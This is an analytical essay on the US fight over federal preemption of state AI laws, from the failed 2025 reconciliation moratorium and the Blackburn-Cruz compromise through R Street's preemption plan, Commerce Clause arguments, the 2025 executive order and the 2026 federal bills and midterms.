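Supporters had put the clause in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue, or that change them only incidentally. The Senate parliamentarian, an adviser on procedure, gives an opinion on each disputed provision, and it takes 60 votes to keep one that breaks the rule.

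A ban on state laws has no obvious effect on the federal budget. The House had attached its clause to $500 million for modernising federal computer systems with AI. Frazier and Thierer report that supporters also argued a uniform national market would increase economic growth and therefore tax revenue. That seems to be the sort of incidental effect the rule excludes.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to the $42.45 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which was meant to extend internet access. In R Street Institute's *US Senate committee pitches AI law moratorium linked to state broadband funding*, Thierer says this "probably makes it more palatable under the Byrd rule". He calls reconciliation the realistic route, though not the preferable one, and hopes that a federal framework will follow.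 Cruz's text also dropped the exemption for criminal penalties. The Center for American Progress, in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, warns that this could have blocked a Utah law that extends the definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images.

After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the condition. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) describes his dispute with Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, over whether states could still lose the original $42.45 billion or only a new sum.

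On 29 June Cruz reached a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had opposed the moratorium. The U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, the text of the deal, cut the pause to five years and applied it only to states that accepted a share of $500 million in new money. A state that took the money and then enforced a forbidden law could lose its "grant funds". The text did not limit that term to the new money, so Cantwell's worry had some basis. But as written, a state could decline the offer and keep its laws.

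That was a serious weakness from R Street's point of view. After a deduction for bulk purchasing agreements, an even split would have given each of the 50 states less than $10 million. California and New York, the states whose rules worry Thierer most, could easily have turned that down. He still backed the deal in R Street's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, which calls five years "a good start" and does not mention the broadband money.

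The compromise repaired the House's drafting. It put "or" between the exception for laws that help AI and the exception for generally applicable laws. It also named examples of generally applicable laws, including those on deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's voice or likeness. But to be exempt, these laws had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden".

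Those words did the deal a lot of harm. Blackburn wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which lets musicians act against AI clones of their voices. Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that she probably failed, because nearly all of that law's burden falls on AI companies. They thought it unlikely that the burden test applied only to the last item on the list, the common law, partly because a comma separates the test from the whole list. They also expected that companies could sue to stop a state from enforcing its laws. The AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, objected that the test could weaken even long-standing common law, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. If so, the compromise undercut R Street's assurance that old laws would continue to protect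 people.

Thierer wrote that he did "not read it that way". He thought the new wording only clarified that general laws were exempt, and that the greater danger was that states would "contort" the exemption to regulate AI under another name. He conceded that "many challenging questions" remained about enforcement, but did not answer the point about the comma or explain why the ELVIS Act's burden would not be disproportionate. His prediction about the states could also be right, but if they could avoid the pause by relabelling their laws, the pause would not have done much about the patchwork.

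### The 99–1 vote

Blackburn withdrew her support late on 30 June. She said the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". At 4:24 the next morning, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt her amendment removing the moratorium (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it. The bill passed at noon by 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

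The margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz voted to remove the provision, as MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* notes, and he has continued to promote the idea. With 47 senators on the Democratic side, the amendment needed only four Republicans to pass. Once the moratorium's supporters could see that they would lose, they had little reason to go on record for it. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, attributes its failure to the drafting and the contortions needed to satisfy the reconciliation rules, not to near-unanimous Senate opposition to a ban on state AI laws.

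Still, the defeat was real. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, had supported the pause, and that it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, as did the attorneys general, so the dispute was not simply between the parties. Blackburn's explanation is probably the best guide to what the Republican doubters wanted. She said that Congress could not block the states until it had passed laws of its own, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a national privacy framework, which she described as "federally preemptive". She objected to preempting state laws without replacing them. Cantwell, too, said after the vote that the Senate could now work on a federal framework. An ordinary bill would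 need 60 votes, which by Bullock's count meant winning over at least seven Democrats.

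## The case for preemption after the moratorium failed

Eleven weeks after the Senate voted down the moratorium, Thierer told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress could either try another one or preempt particular kinds of state rules. He offered a three-part plan for the second option.

Congress would begin by expressly preempting state rules on frontier models and the laboratories that develop them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety of these models, and Congress could give them more money and authority to do so. Thierer said that the costs of state rules on frontier models outweigh any local benefits, but he offered no estimate of either. He also said that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence that federal officials have. *When Should Congress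 Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study of past technologies for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports his point about expertise. It concludes that the case for federal rules is strongest in model development, partly because federal agencies can hire the necessary experts more easily than states can.

The plan would also bar states from requiring audits or impact assessments for bias. Thierer said that if companies are to have such duties at all, Congress should impose them, using existing civil rights standards.

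Thierer proposed that NIST and CAISI run a standing working group of federal and state officials for matters that Congress did not preempt. The group could agree on common definitions for child-safety rules, for example. Common definitions would answer the complaint that states define "high-risk" and even "artificial intelligence" differently, without taking power away from them. But the group might not achieve much, because Thierer did not propose requiring states to adopt its definitions. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which he offered as a model, is voluntary.

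This is much narrower than the clause the House passed in May 2025. States could keep making rules on AI in policing, schools and elections. Thierer also accepted that Congress might add "light-touch" rules, such as transparency requirements, though he did not make preemption conditional on them.

### Developing AI and using it

Thierer sums up the division of labour as development versus use, with Congress deciding how companies may build AI and the states policing what people do with it. Fu and Phillips-Robins also call this "one natural place to start", for economic reasons. A general-purpose model costs a great deal to build, costs little to supply to each extra customer, and is much the same everywhere, so a single set of rules saves a lot. A system that evaluates mortgage applications, by contrast, belongs to a market that states already regulate and know well.

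A state might require frontier developers to report any case in which their model helped someone attack a hospital's computers. The attack is a use of the model, and the hospital may well be in that state. But the duty falls on the developer, and a useful report would have to describe how the company tested the model and what safeguards it built in. Thierer's plan would preempt the law without settling whether it regulates the development or the use of AI, because the plan's first part covers all state regulations "related to AI frontier labs and models". That might be sensible if CAISI received the same report. But if Congress removed the state's rule before creating a federal one, the company would not have to tell any government about the attack.

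Child-safety rules are harder to classify as regulating either development or use. Suppose a state requires chatbots to remind users under 18 every few hours that they are talking to software, and to refer suicidal users to a crisis line. The rule protects children in that state while they use the product, so it looks like a rule on use. However, Thierer wants states to police use through generally applicable laws, after harm has occurred. The chatbot rule applies only to AI and imposes duties beforehand, and a developer might change the model's training to comply with it. Thierer would send child safety to the working group, which would let states keep legislating with common definitions. That is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't follow from the distinction between development and use.

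Frazier and Thierer do not always respect the line either. In 2026 they complained that states and cities were holding back "lifesaving driverless car innovation" and asked Congress for clearer federal guidelines. A driverless taxi on a city street is surely a use of AI, and Fu and Phillips-Robins list self-driving cars among the subjects that states are well placed to regulate.

### The constitutional argument

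Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, so it could enact Thierer's plan even if every state AI law were constitutional. In their February 2026 article, Frazier and Thierer argue that some of those laws may not be. They rely mainly on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that lets courts strike down state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not legislated. A state law is most likely to be struck down if it favours local businesses over those from elsewhere, but one that treats them alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

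Frazier and Thierer argue that when one state changes an AI model, the change affects everyone. A laboratory trains a model on data from across the internet, using data centres in different places, and the resulting files have no fixed location. Frazier and Thierer say nobody can afford to repeat this for each state, and that small changes in training can permanently alter a model's behaviour, much as using salt instead of sugar ruins a batch of cookies.

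But many state rules, such as the disclosure duties in California's and New York's frontier laws, do not require developers to change their models. Frazier and Thierer concede that some rules may not affect the product offered nationwide, but say it is hard to tell which. That is hard to tell for a rule on how a chatbot must answer questions about suicide, but not for a deadline for filing a report.

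Frazier and Thierer next argue that a state rule on an indivisible product reaches beyond the state's borders. This argument has to address *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the farm is. Frazier and Thierer treat the farmers' options as a key factor in the decision. A farmer can raise some pigs to California's standard and the rest as before, but they say an AI company cannot divide a model that way.

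This reading leaves out what hurts their case most. The pork producers argued that the Constitution forbids a state law whose practical effect is to control business in other states, and all nine justices rejected a rule that broad. The producers also argued that California was in effect regulating farms across the country, because the meat from one pig goes to buyers in many states, which made separating the pigs impractical. Frazier and Thierer make a similar argument about AI, but the producers lost. The defeat was narrow, since four justices would have let them try to prove that the burden was too great. A challenge to a state AI law could still succeed, but the challenger would need to show more than effects in other states, and a duty to file a report is a light burden.

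*Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981) supports Frazier and Thierer's argument better. Iowa banned 65-foot trucks from its roads for safety reasons, and the Supreme Court struck down the ban. They argue that Iowa's mistake was to regulate each truck in isolation instead of as a small part of a national transport network. They accept that states may set speed limits, which do not stop the network from working.

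The facts in *Kassel* were unusually bad for the state, though. Neighbouring states allowed the longer trucks, so haulage companies had to go around Iowa or use smaller vehicles, and Iowa had little evidence that the longer trucks were more dangerous. The closest AI equivalent would be a rule that kept a model out of a state for weak reasons. New York considered something similar in a frontier bill that, as Fu and Phillips-Robins described it in September 2025, would have barred the release of models that posed "unreasonable" risks of deadly or costly incidents. No court ruled on the Commerce Clause claim in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado.

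Frazier and Thierer add that AI output is often speech, so some state laws may also violate the First Amendment. This could be a better argument against rules on what chatbots say. But the First Amendment also binds Congress, so the argument applies to federal rules of this kind as much as to state ones.

### Should Congress act first?

Thierer complains that large states are deciding for the whole country, and Governor Kathy Hochul gave him some support when she boasted that New York's frontier law sets the "national standard". Thierer adds that other states then cannot experiment with lighter rules. Congress has sometimes intervened against a single state's law, and Fu and Phillips-Robins give Vermont as the clearest case. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a law replacing it with a far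 weaker federal rule. But Vermont's law also had serious faults, since most experts thought the food posed no additional risk, and it was likely to spread, since about half the states had similar proposals pending. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought Colorado's AI law was arguably both an outlier and flawed, but that other states were not following it.

Since then, Colorado has replaced its law, which other states never copied. But California, New York and Illinois have now all passed laws on frontier models, which makes R Street's worry about rules spreading from state to state somewhat more realistic. That does not settle whether those rules are bad enough to justify overriding them.

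Car emissions are a more useful precedent for R Street. California set the first limits in the early 1960s, and carmakers asked for a national standard only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits. In 1967 Congress overrode state rules but allowed California to seek a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the industry could tolerate two standards but not more. Frazier and Thierer think two would already be too many for AI. They may be right about rules that affect training, because building two versions of a car is much easier than training two versions of a frontier model.

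Thierer told Congress not to wait for courts to decide which state laws go too far. At the same hearing, Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, gave the opposite advice. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards* (2025), he argues that AI is changing too fast for Congress to define it well, and that states have led the regulation of technology for three decades. State laws required websites to publish privacy policies and companies to tell customers about data breaches, and stopped employers from demanding workers' social media passwords. Over the same period, American technology companies became the wealthiest in history.

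Thierer credits that growth to the light federal rules of the 1990s, but neither he nor Richards shows what caused it. Richards shows only that state regulation did not stop it. He goes too far in saying that without state privacy and security laws people would still be afraid to give out their credit card details online, because federal law has capped cardholders' losses from fraud since the 1970s. His examples also mostly concern how companies treat customers and workers, so they offer little evidence about rules on building models. His warning that preemption could block rules on nearly everything people do with a computer applies more to the House's moratorium than to Thierer's later plan.

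R Street has more difficulty explaining what would replace the state rules. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that Congress does not usually preempt state law without a federal substitute. When food companies feared conflicting state rules on nutrition labels, for example, Congress wrote strict national rules that states could enforce but not change. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that under Supreme Court precedent Congress cannot just forbid states to legislate, and must also regulate private actors. That requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds. The Court has accepted the ban on state regulation of air fares because the ban gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares.

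Frazier and Thierer would instead let CAISI establish "guidelines" similar to California's and New York's frontier laws. They do not say whether companies would have to follow these guidelines. If not, Congress would be replacing legal duties with voluntary standards.

### The executive order and the federal bills

President Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to identify the most onerous ones. States with such laws could also lose broadband money from BEAD, the programme that Ted Cruz had used for his version of the moratorium. In September, Thierer had suggested something like the task force when he said the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission might investigate state laws that could give rise to a dormant Commerce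 Clause case.

R Street welcomed the order. R Street's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* describes it as a partial guardrail until Congress acts, and warns federal agencies not to use it to expand their own powers. It argues that the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration already overregulate AI or autonomous systems. Fu and Phillips-Robins had similarly warned supporters of preemption that a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck.

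Brennan Center's *Trump’s AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025) points out that the order could not itself preempt state AI laws, because neither the Constitution nor Congress has given the president that power. R Street did not claim otherwise. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, was still fighting federal preemption almost a year later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

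In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and listed the issues it wanted legislation to cover. Thierer called the proposal "a smart starting point" in an interview carried by longform.social. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* reports that he criticised a draft bill Senator Marsha Blackburn released at about the same time.

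On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first bipartisan proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Unlike the moratorium, it included federal rules to replace state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification, along with a clause restricting state law for three years. Like the first part of Thierer's plan, the draft would make frontier models a federal matter, but it would give developers legal duties where he and Frazier speak of guidelines. It also shares the plan's trouble with boundaries. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questions where development ends and deployment begins, and whether states would have enough room to address other issues.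 In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, the opposite of R Street's usual complaint.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft, with Trahan among its cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties, including independent audits, that vary with the developer's size under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of rules.

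R Street has been clearer about the deals it would refuse. In June, reporters wrote that the White House was considering a deal in which technology companies would support several online safety bills in return for some preemption of state AI laws. In R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills* (2026), Josh Withrow and Thierer urged everyone to reject it. They feared "Swiss cheese" preemption, which would add federal minimum standards but leave existing state rules in force and allow many more. They also thought the safety bills were unconstitutional. The Kids Online Safety Act would make platforms responsible for content that might promote harms as vague as "anxiety", and the App Store Accountability Act would make app stores check the age of every mobile user.

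Nobody had published the AI half of the deal, so the "Swiss cheese" charge was a guess. The objection to the safety bills was better grounded, and it fits Frazier and Thierer's concern about state rules on speech. But opposing those bills makes preemption harder to pass. In 2025, Blackburn had named the Kids Online Safety Act, a version of which the Senate passed in 2024, as one of the laws she wanted in place before Congress blocked state laws. If preemption depends on the votes of senators who want that bill, R Street would apparently rather give up preemption than accept the bill.

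R Street also opposes some federal rules on AI itself. R Street's *Beyond the Screen* (2026) argues against a national ban on minors' use of personalised chatbots. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause AI development indefinitely, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman call the bill authoritarian in R Street's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), and warn of damage to economic growth, national security and free speech. A nationwide pause would apply equally in every state, so R Street's opposition shows that it cares more about light rules than uniform ones. Its preference for Congress over the states makes sense only while Congress seems likely to regulate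 less.

The November 2026 midterms made that less certain by giving Democrats control of both chambers. By early December Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI rules, and any bill still pending when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

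In R Street's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026), Thierer predicts that the new Congress will probably spend more time on investigations and subpoenas than on working with the White House, and is unlikely to produce comprehensive AI legislation. States would then keep adding laws on chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing, start regulating robots, and attach more conditions to data centres. Londono is more hopeful in the libertarian Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026). Members of the new Congress want heavier regulation, but their bills must survive a veto from a president who wants light rules, which could push both sides towards modest legislation. Fu and Phillips-Robins's finding that major past preemption laws were typically bipartisan gives this some support.

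Thierer's September 2025 plan might not prevent much of what he predicts, even if Congress adopted it. Rules on deepfakes and pricing mostly concern how people use AI, and the plan leaves chatbot safety to a working group. He and Frazier wrote in February that Congress should "obviously" leave local decisions about data centres to the states.
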